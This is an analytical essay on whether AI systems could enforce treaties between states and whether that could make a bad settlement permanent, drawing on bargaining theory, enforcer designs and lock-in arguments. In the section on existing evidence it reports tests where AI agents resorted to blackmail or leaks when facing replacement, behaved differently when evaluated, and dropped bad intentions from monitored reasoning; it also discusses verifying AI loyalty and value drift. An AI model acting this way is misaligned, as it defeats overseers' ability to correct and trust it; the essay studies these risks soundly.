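# AI-enforced international agreements and the risk of making a bad settlement permanent

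## Why states cannot bind themselves, and what an AI enforcer would change

An AI-enforced agreement is an agreement between states in which AI systems that no party can override alone detect and punish breaches, or make them impossible. No such agreement exists, and even an ordinary treaty about AI looks distant. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI involving the United States. States have often failed to reach agreements that would suit them all because none could be sure the others would keep their word, and some of these failures have ended in war. AI enforcement attracts attention because a reliable enforcer would remove that uncertainty.

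An AI enforcer good enough to end wars over broken promises could also hold everyone to a bad bargain. States have escaped some bad treaties because the human institutions enforcing them decayed, lost interest or changed sides. A machine that did none of these things could hold the parties to any terms indefinitely. The terms (who gets what, what nobody may do, and how any of this may change) make up the *settlement*. The *enforcer* is the AI system or systems that uphold it.

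How much weight to give the worry depends partly on what the enforcer would be good for, which depends on why states cannot bind themselves without one.

### Why states that want peace still arm and fight

The usual starting point is the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. The classic treatment is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's colonies, whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a large fleet, the British thought it was meant for use against them. Jervis judged that they were partly right but overlooked how exposed German trade already was to British ships.

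Good intentions today do not solve this problem, because leaders "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". A government that sincerely wants to leave its neighbour alone may change its mind, or lose office to people who never agreed. There is no authority above states to enforce the promise.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that the main thing to explain is why states fail to reach a settlement they would both prefer to war. War harms both sides. If both know that, they should be able to find some division of whatever they are quarrelling over that leaves each better off than fighting for it. Saying that states fight because nobody prevents them does not explain why they don't agree to such a division.

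Suppose A and B dispute a prize that they can divide in any proportion. Let p be A's chance of winning a war for the whole of it, and let a and b be the costs of the war to A and B, as fractions of the prize. A expects p − a from fighting, and B expects 1 − p − b. Any deal that gives A a share between p − a and p + b is therefore better than war for both. This interval is the *bargaining range*, and its width, a + b, is the total cost of the war.

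Fearon's argument assumes, among other things, that the states do not enjoy gambling and that the prize is divisible. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that the argument holds without these assumptions. If only one claimant can have the throne or the holy site, the two sides can hold a lottery with the same odds as the war, and both avoid the destruction of a war. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result. Powell compares this to two firms that would rather go to arbitration than to court, which saves them money only if the loser cannot ignore the ruling and sue anyway.

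So a deal exists, and Fearon found two mechanisms that could stop even rational leaders from reaching it. One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has a reason to bluff. Before its 1904 war with Russia, Japan could not simply announce how good its forces were, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

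The other mechanism is the *commitment problem*, in which a deal that all sides prefer fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and cannot credibly promise not to. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Repeated dealings often teach people to cooperate, but they do not help here because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly is killed and cannot respond in a later round.

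Which mechanism matters more is still debated, and the answer affects how useful an enforcer would be. Powell thinks scholars have relied too heavily on private information to explain war. It explains long wars poorly, because after a few years of fighting the two sides know each other well. It also fits 1939 poorly. The more certain Britain became of Hitler's aims as war approached, the less willing it was to accommodate him.

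### A worked example

This example is adapted from one of Fearon's. A and B must divide something worth 100. Either can start a war, which costs each side 10 and gives the winner everything. B's chance of winning is 0.5 today but will soon fall to 0.2 because A is growing.

| | B's chance of winning | What A expects from war | What B expects from war | Shares for B that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
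| Now | 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| Later | 0.2 | 70 | 10 | 10 to 30 |

If B fights now, it expects 40, which is half of the 100 at stake minus its costs of 10. If it waits, A will be stronger and able to get 70 by fighting, so A will never leave B more than 30. A may sincerely promise today to be generous, but B can foresee that A will have a strong incentive to renegotiate once it is stronger. B therefore attacks now, and the war destroys 20 that the two could have shared.

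In Fearon's account, B, the declining state, fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A has grown, even though it does not expect A to attack it later. Both sides agree about the odds and understand each other's motives, so the war does not result from misjudgment.

Powell's general condition is that fighting breaks out when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after subtracting what each side could expect to get by war. In the example, A's expected payoff from war rises by 30, from 40 to 70, while the surplus today is 20 (100 − 40 − 40). If B's chance of winning had fallen only to 0.4, A's expected payoff would have risen by 10. A later bargain would then have given B between 30 and 50, and peace would have been possible as long as B could count on more than 40.

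Now suppose A can bind itself. Both sides prefer any share for B between 40 and 60 to war, and B has no reason to attack if A cannot take the share back. An even split gives A 50. Once A has grown, it could get 70 by fighting, or as much as 90 by threatening to fight, since B would accept 10 rather than go to war. An enforcer therefore has to penalize a breach by more than 40 or make it impossible.

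Binding enforcement can also lock in a bad bargain. A will eventually want to leave, and it will be able to say truthfully that the terms no longer match the balance of power. An enforcer that released A on those grounds would be useless to B. But an enforcer that holds A to the agreement will also hold a party that has found the terms cruel or foolish, unless its designers gave it some way to tell the two cases apart.

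The example depends heavily on two simplifications. The first is that the winner of a war keeps the prize permanently and the loser never fights again. If B's victory lasted only a few years, attacking now would be worth much less. The second is that nearly all of the value comes in the later period, after power has shifted. If half of the 100 were available immediately, A could give B that entire half, and 50 is more than the 40 that B expects from war. The commitment problem is worst when little of the value is available now compared with later.

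Before 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Austria feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. A Russian promise of restraint might have suited everyone, but Fearon thinks it would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. The German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that fear of decline made them more willing to risk war, but he does not claim that the lack of an enforceable promise caused the war.

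Sometimes a concession itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use them to press for more, and a war followed that both sides had reason to avoid. Disarmament agreements have the same problem, since a state that gives up weapons also gives up some of its means of holding the other side to the deal.

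### What an enforcer would add

People often conflate verification with enforcement. *Verification* means establishing whether a party is complying, and *enforcement* means making breach impossible or worse for that party than compliance. Verification would help with private information, and it would help states that could survive being cheated for long enough to respond. It would do little for B, because even perfect inspection of A would only show B that its position was getting worse.

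AI could make an exception possible. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, which discusses bargaining between AI systems, distinguishes an arbitrator that punishes those who break their commitments from one that only checks whether the commitments are sincere. Checking is enough when the arbitrator can inspect the machine that will carry out the promise. If B could confirm that AI systems built to uphold the treaty controlled every weapon A might use against B, a later change of heart by A would not matter much. Human armies have never offered a comparable assurance. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes such a treaty, in which two countries verify that all military and law-enforcement AI on both sides is loyal to the agreement.

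It is uncertain whether anyone could confirm this. Leskelä doubts that AI systems trained by current methods will be easy to interpret, even for other AI systems. A state that can commit to keeping the peace could also commit just as firmly to carrying out a threat.

An enforcer would not remove every cause of war either. Fearon set aside leaders whose biases make them misjudge the harm a war would do, and leaders who gain from a war while their citizens suffer, though he thought both important in practice. The essay *Freeing Thucydides*, posted on the forum LessWrong, adds parties who value each other's losses for their own sake. Because they don't see destruction as a waste, avoiding war doesn't create the surplus that makes a deal possible.

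An AI-enforced agreement also differs from a world government. *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A treaty that only banned one class of weapon would need at least enough of the first power to protect its enforcer, and almost none of the second.

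*Freeing Thucydides* predicts that small agreements would grow into comprehensive ones, perhaps quickly, because parties that had accepted one such deal would prefer to rule out military force permanently. The essay describes itself as speculative, and this prediction goes well beyond what Fearon and Powell established. They showed that some peaceful division is better than a particular war, which does not imply that states would want to settle every future dispute at once.

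*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. An *intelligence explosion* is a period of very fast progress in which AI systems improve AI. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others.

In the example, if A went through an intelligence explosion first and gained a decisive advantage, B's chance of winning a later war would be close to zero. A could then expect about 90 from war, which is 50 more than before, while the surplus would still be 20. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state develops AI far beyond human ability.

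So AI might supply the enforcer, but it also makes the commitment problem worse. *Freeing Thucydides* accepts this but expects the higher stakes to push states towards negotiation as well. A reader of the essay objected that higher stakes might equally push states into war, and that the argument needs some reason to think AI will improve coordination faster than it raises the danger of one side taking everything. The objection seems right, because bargaining theory doesn't guarantee that the enforcer will arrive before the shift in power.

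In game theory, an *equilibrium* is a situation in which no party gains by changing its own conduct alone, and it can be bad for everyone in it. Jervis borrows an example from Rousseau, in which hunters will eat well if they all stay at their posts and trap a stag. They chase rabbits instead because each suspects that the others will. Once they are all chasing rabbits, no hunter does better by going back to wait for the stag alone. An enforcer could move the hunters to the better outcome, or it could keep them in the worse one by punishing anyone who stopped chasing rabbits.

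That leaves three questions. Could AI enforcement last for centuries or longer? What terms would it enforce, given that the parties would write them under pressure and with unequal power? Even if the terms were good, would there be something wrong with making them permanent?

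## How AI systems could enforce an agreement between states

In the worked example, A keeps its promise to B only if A would lose more than 40 by breaking it, or if A cannot break it at all. Researchers have proposed at least six ways AI could bring that about, which differ mainly in who ends up holding the weapons. Four appear in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), in which Moorhouse considers a deal between the United States and China to divide future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate. Past arms control treaties and the European Union include parts of some of these designs, but nobody has built any of them with AI.

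### Designs in which each side keeps its own forces

The most familiar design is matched growth. The two states agree to grow in proportion, so that the balance of power stays roughly where it was when they signed, and each retaliates if the other grows too fast. Each government controls its own forces. In the example, if B kept pace with A, B's chance of winning would stay at 0.5, and A would gain nothing by going to war over an even split.

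Moorhouse argues that for this to work, each side has to be able to see what the other has, both have to care enough about the future, and no single breach can be decisive. An example shows why the last condition matters. Suppose each side gets 5 a year while the deal holds. A side that breaches it gets 8 in the first year, before the other responds, and 3 a year after that. Let δ be the value today of receiving 1 next year. Keeping the deal is then worth 5/(1 − δ), and breaking it is worth 8 + 3δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is better whenever δ is above 0.6, and most governments would value the future that much. But if a breach wins everything, and the side that breaches gets 10 a year from then on, breaking the deal is better however much that side values the future.

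Matched growth depends on technology that the parties do not choose. Satellites and inspectors could count missiles under SALT and START, the treaties that limited American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear arsenals. But Moorhouse worries that a state could secretly amass whatever it needed to break away in an intelligence explosion. As a precaution, each side could deliberately stay vulnerable, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues developed a version for AI called "mutual assured AI malfunction". If each side can disable the other's AI systems, the leader needs a much larger lead before it would gain from breaking the deal.

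Matched growth hardly needs an AI enforcer, but a government may decide not to retaliate once a breach has succeeded, because retaliation may only add to the damage. Its rival may count on that. A state could get around this by handing the decision to an AI system programmed to retaliate anyway. The Soviet Dead Hand, a system for launching nuclear missiles even after an attack had killed the country's leaders, was a crude precedent. Moorhouse thinks an AI version could answer a small breach with a small response.

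Each state could also give an AI system the means to damage that state itself, and the system would use them if the state broke the agreement.

B then has to establish that A's device would fire on A, and A has an incentive to install one that looks right but does nothing. Leskelä noticed a similar gap when discussing AI systems that redesign themselves to be readable. An inspector who understood every part of such a system would still not know whether it had secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand. A could likewise show B a genuine device after arranging a way to cut its power. The device could also mistake lawful conduct for a breach and punish a state that had kept its word.

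### Designs in which the parties share an enforcer

The two states could instead build an enforcer together. Moorhouse imagines an impartial military, strong enough to deter either state from breaking the deal and controlled by AI systems that must uphold it. A world police force has never been feasible, because any force strong enough to be credible is also the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Moorhouse suggests that this problem might matter much less with AI in command, because the parties would design the AI's motives jointly and could, in principle, make them tamper-proof and easy to verify.

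Joint construction makes verification easier, because B doesn't need access to A's secret facilities to inspect something that B's own engineers helped to build. Leskelä argues that when AI systems with similar abilities jointly build an arbitrator, each can be fairly confident that none of the others has secretly biased it. That condition is demanding, because once A's engineers or AI systems are far ahead, B could watch every step of the work and still miss what A had put in. The states would therefore have to build the enforcer before the shift in power that makes them need it.

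The enforcer would also need a share of both parties' growth, because a force that can deter A today could not deter A once A is ten times stronger. Leskelä expects substantial running costs even for an arbitrator that only verifies promises, and doubts that the gains from trust would always cover them. In the example, avoiding war saves 20, so an enforcer that cost more than 20 would not be worth having. The states would also have built the joint military so that neither could stop it alone, even if it turned out to have the wrong goals.

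States can also share more gently by merging a function they both run, so that each comes to rely on the other. Moorhouse gives the example of the European Union, whose early members gradually merged their trade policy, competition regulation and, in some cases, currencies, partly to make conflict between them harder to imagine. In 2025, Goldstein and Salib proposed that rival powers develop frontier AI jointly.

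Both sides share control of a merged function, so the main thing to verify is that neither has kept a private replacement. Merging makes leaving harder, but a state can still leave, as Britain left the European Union in 2020. This design is probably also the slowest to set up, so it could fail if power shifts within a few years.

### Designs that make the AI systems loyal to the treaty

*Persistent Path-Dependence*, a Forethought essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, first describes how a single dominant power could use AI to fix its constitution, then argues that two countries could do much the same with a treaty. They would train an AGI that understands the treaty and has the goal of enforcing it. All military and police AI on both sides, including robots, would be loyal to the treaty, so the countries would not need a separate army to enforce it. These systems would prevent breaches,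 partly by watching for anyone trying to build disloyal military or police systems, and would refer disputes to the AGI. MacAskill adds that stored copies of the AGI would guard against loss and drift.

Under this design, A's own forces could refuse their government's order to attack. The parties would have to verify the loyalty of all these systems, because a hidden factory making disloyal drones could undo the arrangement. A large human army could also undo it, so the design makes sense only once machines do most of the fighting. People would also need to be able to read an AGI's goals from its neural weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. MacAskill claims only that future advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, would make this possible in principle.

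*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a more modest approach. Governments might use AI agents for work ranging from logistics to intelligence, and these agents would obey their government except where an instruction would breach a designated treaty. Before accepting a goal or taking a step, an agent would look for provisions it might breach and reason through the plausible readings of each one. If the text is unclear, it could consult other international law or the rulings of a tribunal. It would then estimate the probability of a breach and refuse if that probability is above a limit, which the treaty could set.

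The paper's case for this starts with the trouble that ordinary AI agents could cause. An agent that is loyal to its government and indifferent to law has no career to protect and little reason to leak. It might break a treaty without orders because it judged that its government would benefit. Other states could not tell whether someone had ordered the breach and would tend to assume that someone had. A government that fully intended to comply would struggle to prove it. Experiments cited in the paper found that delegating tasks to AI can make people behave more dishonestly, and that machine agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

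Such agents could fail to enforce a treaty in many ways. If the treaty covers only some of a government's agents, the government can move the forbidden work to another department. A team of agents can divide an illegal operation into steps, each of which looks lawful to the agent performing it. An agent might also reason that treaties bind states and therefore do not apply to it, so the paper suggests naming the covered agents in the treaty. Because these agents only refuse to take part, they would not stop A from using soldiers or AI without the constraint. They would protect B only to the extent that A's power depended on them.

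Moorhouse notes that states could combine several of these mechanisms, and is more hopeful than not that some combination would work, though fairly unsure. Leaders might also find the most promising mechanisms too strange to rely on.

### The verification regress

Each of these designs gives B something new to verify. Moorhouse says of self-binding devices that the original worry about observing the other side returns "just one layer removed". If A installs a device to prevent itself from attacking, B needs to know whether the device works. If B examines the device with software that reads the goals of AI systems, B needs to know that the software is accurate and that A has not trained its system to fool the software. Another AI system could check the software, but B would have to trust that system too.

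*Treaty-Following AI* describes the same problem. A government could reassure others by publishing the instructions that its agents run on, but the others would need a way to confirm that the agents run on those instructions and continue to do so.

A more intelligent checker might still not understand the parties well enough. Leskelä considers an arbitrator with vastly more computing power than the parties and asks how large the gap would need to be. Humans have billions of neurons, but when Leskelä was writing, years of research had left the behaviour of a nematode worm with 302 neurons mostly unexplained.

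In practice, the regress can stop at evidence that is hard to fake. A state might try to hide a data centre by renting capacity abroad, converting a Bitcoin mine or building underground, but *Treaty-Following AI* concludes that many states would struggle to keep it hidden from location tracking, power-grid analysis and ordinary espionage. The parties could also rely on the agents' behaviour, testing them until both sides accepted their answers. People already trust judges whose minds they cannot read, largely because the judges decide similar cases consistently. But an AI agent might behave well only when observed, and it might become so skilled at legal argument that nobody could spot a false justification.

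Moorhouse has a different reply, which is that a deal does not need to be guaranteed to work. If it is attractive enough, both sides can accept some chance that it falls apart. The worked example gives an idea of how much assurance would be enough. Suppose B gets 50 if the enforcer works. If the enforcer fails, A will be strong enough to leave B with 10. Attacking now is worth 40 to B. If q is the chance that the enforcer works, B prefers the deal when

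50q + 10(1 − q) > 40,

which means that q has to be above 0.75. If A offered B 60 instead of 50, anything above 0.6 would do, so a generous settlement can partly make up for a doubtful enforcer. If A were heading for an intelligence explosion and failure would leave B with nothing, B would need more than 0.8 to accept an even split.

This is a good answer to the claim that the regress rules out agreement altogether, but it works less well if B cannot reliably estimate q. A knows whether its device is genuine and B does not, which reintroduces private information, Fearon's other cause of war. Repeating a check may not help either. If A's systems can fool an interpretability method, using that method at three levels gives B no more assurance than using it once.

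### Who decides what the treaty means

Even a perfectly loyal enforcer would need to know what the treaty requires, and no treaty covers every case. Whoever decides the unclear cases is in effect writing part of the settlement. Suppose a treaty bans the use of AI agents to automate AI research, and an agent corrects an error in the code for training a new model. If that counts as a breach, A may have to shut down much of its AI industry, but if it doesn't, the ban may achieve very little.

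The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires an interpreter to read a treaty's terms in good faith, according to their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter must also consider how the parties have since applied the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* finds nothing in these rules that excludes an AI interpreter, although the AI's readings would not by themselves bind anyone else.

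The rules often allow several defensible answers. A neutral judge looks for the best one, while a government's lawyers may look for the one most favourable to it. According to the paper, states probably would not deploy agents that ignored their interests entirely, so two countries' agents may each interpret the same sentence in their own country's favour. That might be tolerable in a trade agreement, but it would be much more dangerous if each side's interpretation could trigger automatic retaliation.

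Negotiators could try to leave less room for argument. AI agents can work through far longer texts than people can, so a treaty could set out separate obligations for individual military bases or data centres. But negotiators may not have time to write such detailed terms, or may agree only on generalities, and a longer text is more likely to contain contradictions. Negotiators could also tell the enforcer to take the stricter reading when in doubt. That would be predictable, but it would extend the enforcer's reach every time something unforeseen happened.

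Another option in *Treaty-Following AI* is a human tribunal whose rulings the agents must follow. The tribunal could decide hypothetical cases in advance to guide the agents when real ones arose. But tribunals can go beyond their intended role. The treaty that founded the World Trade Organization reserved interpretation for representatives of its members, yet the organisation's dispute panels and Appellate Body came to do much of it, and states eventually contested the Appellate Body's role. A state that dislikes a tribunal's rulings can often leave the treaty, but if an enforcer prevented it from leaving, the tribunal's mistakes would be much more serious.

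Under MacAskill's design, the treaty's own AGI would settle disputes by interpreting the rules, judging the parties and directing the forces that carry out its judgment. Human courts depend on other people to enforce their decisions, and those people sometimes refuse. The AGI would have no such check unless the parties added one. The parties would also compete over which AI interprets the treaty. Moorhouse, writing about private deals, suggests that the two sides agree beforehand on an AI model and the exact question to ask it, but concedes that they would negotiate over both.

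A party could also try to influence the interpreter after signing. Because later practice counts as evidence of what a treaty means, a state could flood the internet with false accounts of how the parties had applied it. *Treaty-Following AI* cites 2025 studies of the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. The agents could instead rely only on authenticated records, but whoever kept those records would then have some of the interpreter's power.

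### What exists and what remains a proposal

AI does not enforce any agreement between states today, but some of the necessary parts exist separately. AI companies already train models to follow written documents, called constitutions or model specs, and a treaty could serve as another such document. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written legal arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a well-known mock trial in international law. *Treaty-Following AI* reports that the arguments received average to superior scores, and some were nearly perfect. The judges still found them weak on substantive analysis.

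The paper also describes experiments in which Deeks and Hollis asked AI models to identify rules of customary international law. The models described the correct method, but further questioning revealed that they had done something closer to a general literature search and had relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profits. This is a problem for any treaty whose parties want to check an agent's reasoning, because a model's account of how it reached a legal conclusion may be wrong even when the conclusion looks plausible.

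There is also evidence that agents do not always stay within their instructions. In tests that the paper cites, a range of leading agents resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or when a company's new direction conflicted with their original goal, often despite direct commands not to. Other experiments found that models can change their behaviour when they recognise that they are being evaluated, and that penalising bad intentions in a model's written reasoning can teach it to leave them out. These tests put models in unusual situations and do not show how often the same things happen in ordinary use, but an enforcer would face unusual situations and strong pressure as part of its job. *Treaty-Following AI* concludes that current agents are probably too brittle and unreliable for its proposal, which is meant for more capable successors.

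Verification is in a similar state. In other industries, companies have reassured foreign governments by letting them examine source code in secure facilities, and chips can already run software in protected areas called trusted execution environments. For further research, the paper suggests monitoring data centres' energy use to detect hidden computation, comparing a running model's weights with those of an approved copy, and having a certified third-party agent randomly audit other agents' legal judgments. Developers replace their models often, so even if these checks worked, the parties would have to repeat them for each new version or forbid changes to the approved one.

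Diplomacy on AI has not yet reached the stage of enforcement. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In the official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council calls it AI. Both governments presumably know what is meant, but an enforcer reading the two texts literally might conclude that one covers far fewer systems than the other.

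US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of this commits either country to limits that the other could verify. Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

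Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Jervis's point about leaders and their successors applies here, since such an assurance lasts only while both men hold office.

Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more generally that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. If the principle holds, it will conflict with several of the designs, including a device that retaliates without human approval and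 a joint army under AI command. Agents that only refuse unlawful orders would be easier to reconcile with it, because people would still decide whether to use force.

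## Why an enforced agreement could last indefinitely

Most political arrangements have ended sooner than their founders hoped. Hitler said his Reich would last a thousand years, but it lasted 12. The Aztec empire lasted about a century. If AI-enforced agreements followed the same pattern, they would be treaties with unusually strong enforcement, and a bad one would eventually end.

The most detailed case for expecting something different is in *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), which argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Forethought's 2023 release of the same document stresses that it mostly discusses what people could do, and only briefly considers whether anyone would want to do it.

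### What counts as lock-in

Suppose two states build a joint enforcer and agree that their leaders can dissolve it at any time if both press a button. If the leaders have stopped ageing and both like the arrangement, anyone who knew them well would predict that neither will ever press the button.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes lock-in as key aspects of civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". By that standard this treaty is probably not locked in, since it would be easy to end. Finnveden and colleagues would count it as locked in, because they define lock-in by how likely different outcomes are. On their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. The probabilities are those that an extremely well-informed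 observer would give after watching millions of similar civilisations.

They avoid Ord's definition because it requires deciding who can change what, which is often unclear. The enforcer in the example may be physically able to dissolve the treaty, but its designers made sure it would never want to, so it is hard to say whether change is possible.

MacAskill prefers the term *persistent path-dependence*, by which he means effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change how good we should expect the future to be. One of his central cases is a regime whose rulers could alter it but won't. He thinks the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* is the best available, and that lock-in in this sense is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp boundary. But lock-in doesn't have to affect how good we should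 expect the future to be. If a treaty settled forever which of two equally decent states controls the Moon, it would be lock-in for Finnveden and colleagues, but not persistent path-dependence for MacAskill.

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of a definition based on probability. It treats people who rashly fix their current opinions in place the same way as people who have thought for a long time and remain open to persuasion, but are unlikely to change their minds. That difference matters for judging whether permanence is bad, but probability is the right measure for working out whether it is possible, so *lock-in* below means an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely.

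### Storing the terms without loss

*AGI and Lock-in* argues from four premises: an institution can store its values without loss, build AI that pursues them, correct any drift, and prevent disruption.

A written treaty preserves its words but loses most of what its negotiators had in mind. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a technology invented last year. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing whole minds. An AGI could spend a long time discussing difficult cases with the negotiators, and the parties could then keep a copy of it. If it becomes possible to run a copy of a human brain on a computer, the parties could also store copies of the negotiators' brains.

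The copies would be digital, so the parties could protect them from decay by making several and trusting the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, the copies fail independently, and at the end of each year the system repairs any damaged copy to match the rest. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail in the same year. The chance of that is

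3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, at least three have to fail, and the chance drops to about 1 in 100,000.

Whether this is good enough depends on how long the agreement has to last. If r is the yearly risk of collapse, the agreement's chance of surviving a million years is (1 − r)^1,000,000. For that chance to be at least one half, r has to be below about 7 in 10 million.

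| Copies | Yearly chance that the majority fails | Years until a failure is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 69 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 2,300 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 70,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 2 million |

Seven copies are enough to last a million years, while five fall well short. Real systems can be more reliable with less redundancy. Information theory shows that for long messages, a fixed multiple of extra storage can make the chance of error as small as you like. Computation is a bit harder to protect because errors can build up from step to step, but the extra hardware needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

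This depends on the copies failing independently. If one corruption in a hundred has a cause that affects every copy at once, the yearly risk is at least 1 in 10,000 however many copies there are, and the agreement has an even chance of being lost within about 7,000 years. Finnveden and colleagues think independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for anything larger, since a meteor that hits a computer damages all of its data together. They propose spreading the copies around the world, so that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

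Storing copies far apart protects against meteors and earthquakes, but not against a weakness the copies share. An argument that would lead one copy to misread the treaty would also mislead an identical copy on another continent. Error correction keeps the data intact and the program running as written, but it cannot prevent a correctly running program from learning something that changes its goals.

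### Building an enforcer that stays loyal

Getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend is known as the *alignment problem*, and Finnveden and colleagues agree that nobody has solved it. But they think lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version. The AI would need only roughly human ability, and it could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could forbid anyone from using less trustworthy AI that worked better. Its values would only have to be close to those of its makers. For example, an enforcer that prevents the use of weapons of mass destruction can get some borderline cases wrong as long as it stops all the flagrant ones. The researchers conclude that people could probably solve this version, given enough time and investment.

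There may not be enough time to solve alignment. But if alignment fails and developers keep building more capable AI anyway, misaligned AI systems would probably end up ruling the world, according to the paper, and ordinary politics, with its short-lived treaties, would not continue. Unsolved alignment is therefore a good objection to relying on an AI enforcer, but it gives little reason to worry less about permanence.

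An enforcer that starts out loyal could still undergo *value drift*, an unintended change over time in the goals it pursues. Human values shift with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. An AI system need not share all of these weaknesses, but it would have to keep learning about the world to do its job. Its goals might be spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be, rather than stored separately from what it learns. In that case, learning could change them. Learning could also change the concepts that its goals depend on. A ban on weapons could change a great deal if the enforcer came to understand "weapon" differently.

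The proposed remedy is to consult a fresh copy of the original AI, which has had no chance to drift. For example, if someone invents a machine 200 years after signing that might count as a weapon, the institution would start up a copy and ask it whether the machine does. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

The fresh copy knows nothing about the last 200 years, so something has to brief it, and the briefing could bias its answer. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting many copies and giving them the evidence in different orders. Some could advise on how to brief the others, and then all of them could compare conclusions. If the verdict depends on the order, something has gone wrong. Another warning sign is that a less informed copy hears a fair summary of a better informed copy's reasoning and concludes that the reasoning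 breaks a rule the original never wanted broken.

The same approach can apply to everyday work. For routine tasks, the institution could use systems that it often resets to a thoroughly tested state. Systems that need years of experience would work under supervisors that had less experience and had changed less.

Sometimes the copies would keep disagreeing. An institution that was afraid enough of drift could then choose an option that was clearly not catastrophic and keep its systems away from the troublesome argument. It could also stop investigating philosophical questions that might unsettle it, or halt technological progress so that new cases stopped arising. Because these methods don't distinguish between corruption and learning, they would also block changes in the enforcer's values that most people would welcome.

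Testing also can't cover every input, because some are easy to recognise but practically impossible to produce in advance, such as the two prime factors of a certain 617-digit number. An AI could behave perfectly until somebody showed it those factors. Finnveden and colleagues would supervise the AI whenever such an input appeared and use tools that read its internal computations. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay a lot could eventually build AGI that was transparent enough.

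They consider the premises about storing values and preventing disruption solid, but they are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability in those areas, but they cannot identify and rule out every source of change. Even so, they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating completely. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they would put the probability that this is feasible at 20% or higher.

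These seem like reasonable guesses, but the lack of a known objection counts for less when the standard is so demanding. Testers would need more than 4 million years of operation without a failure to be 95% confident, from testing alone, that the yearly risk of collapse was below 7 in 10 million. They could divide those years among many simulated copies, but only for situations they knew how to simulate. The parties to a treaty might never know whether what they had built would last ten thousand years or ten million.

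### What could still bring it down

In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), Karnofsky argues that advanced technology could remove nearly all the obstacles that stopped so many emperors and dictators from keeping things as they wanted. Powerful people died, and much changed with each handover. New generations grew up with different values. Governments could not see most of what was happening in their own territory, and droughts or shortages upset their plans.

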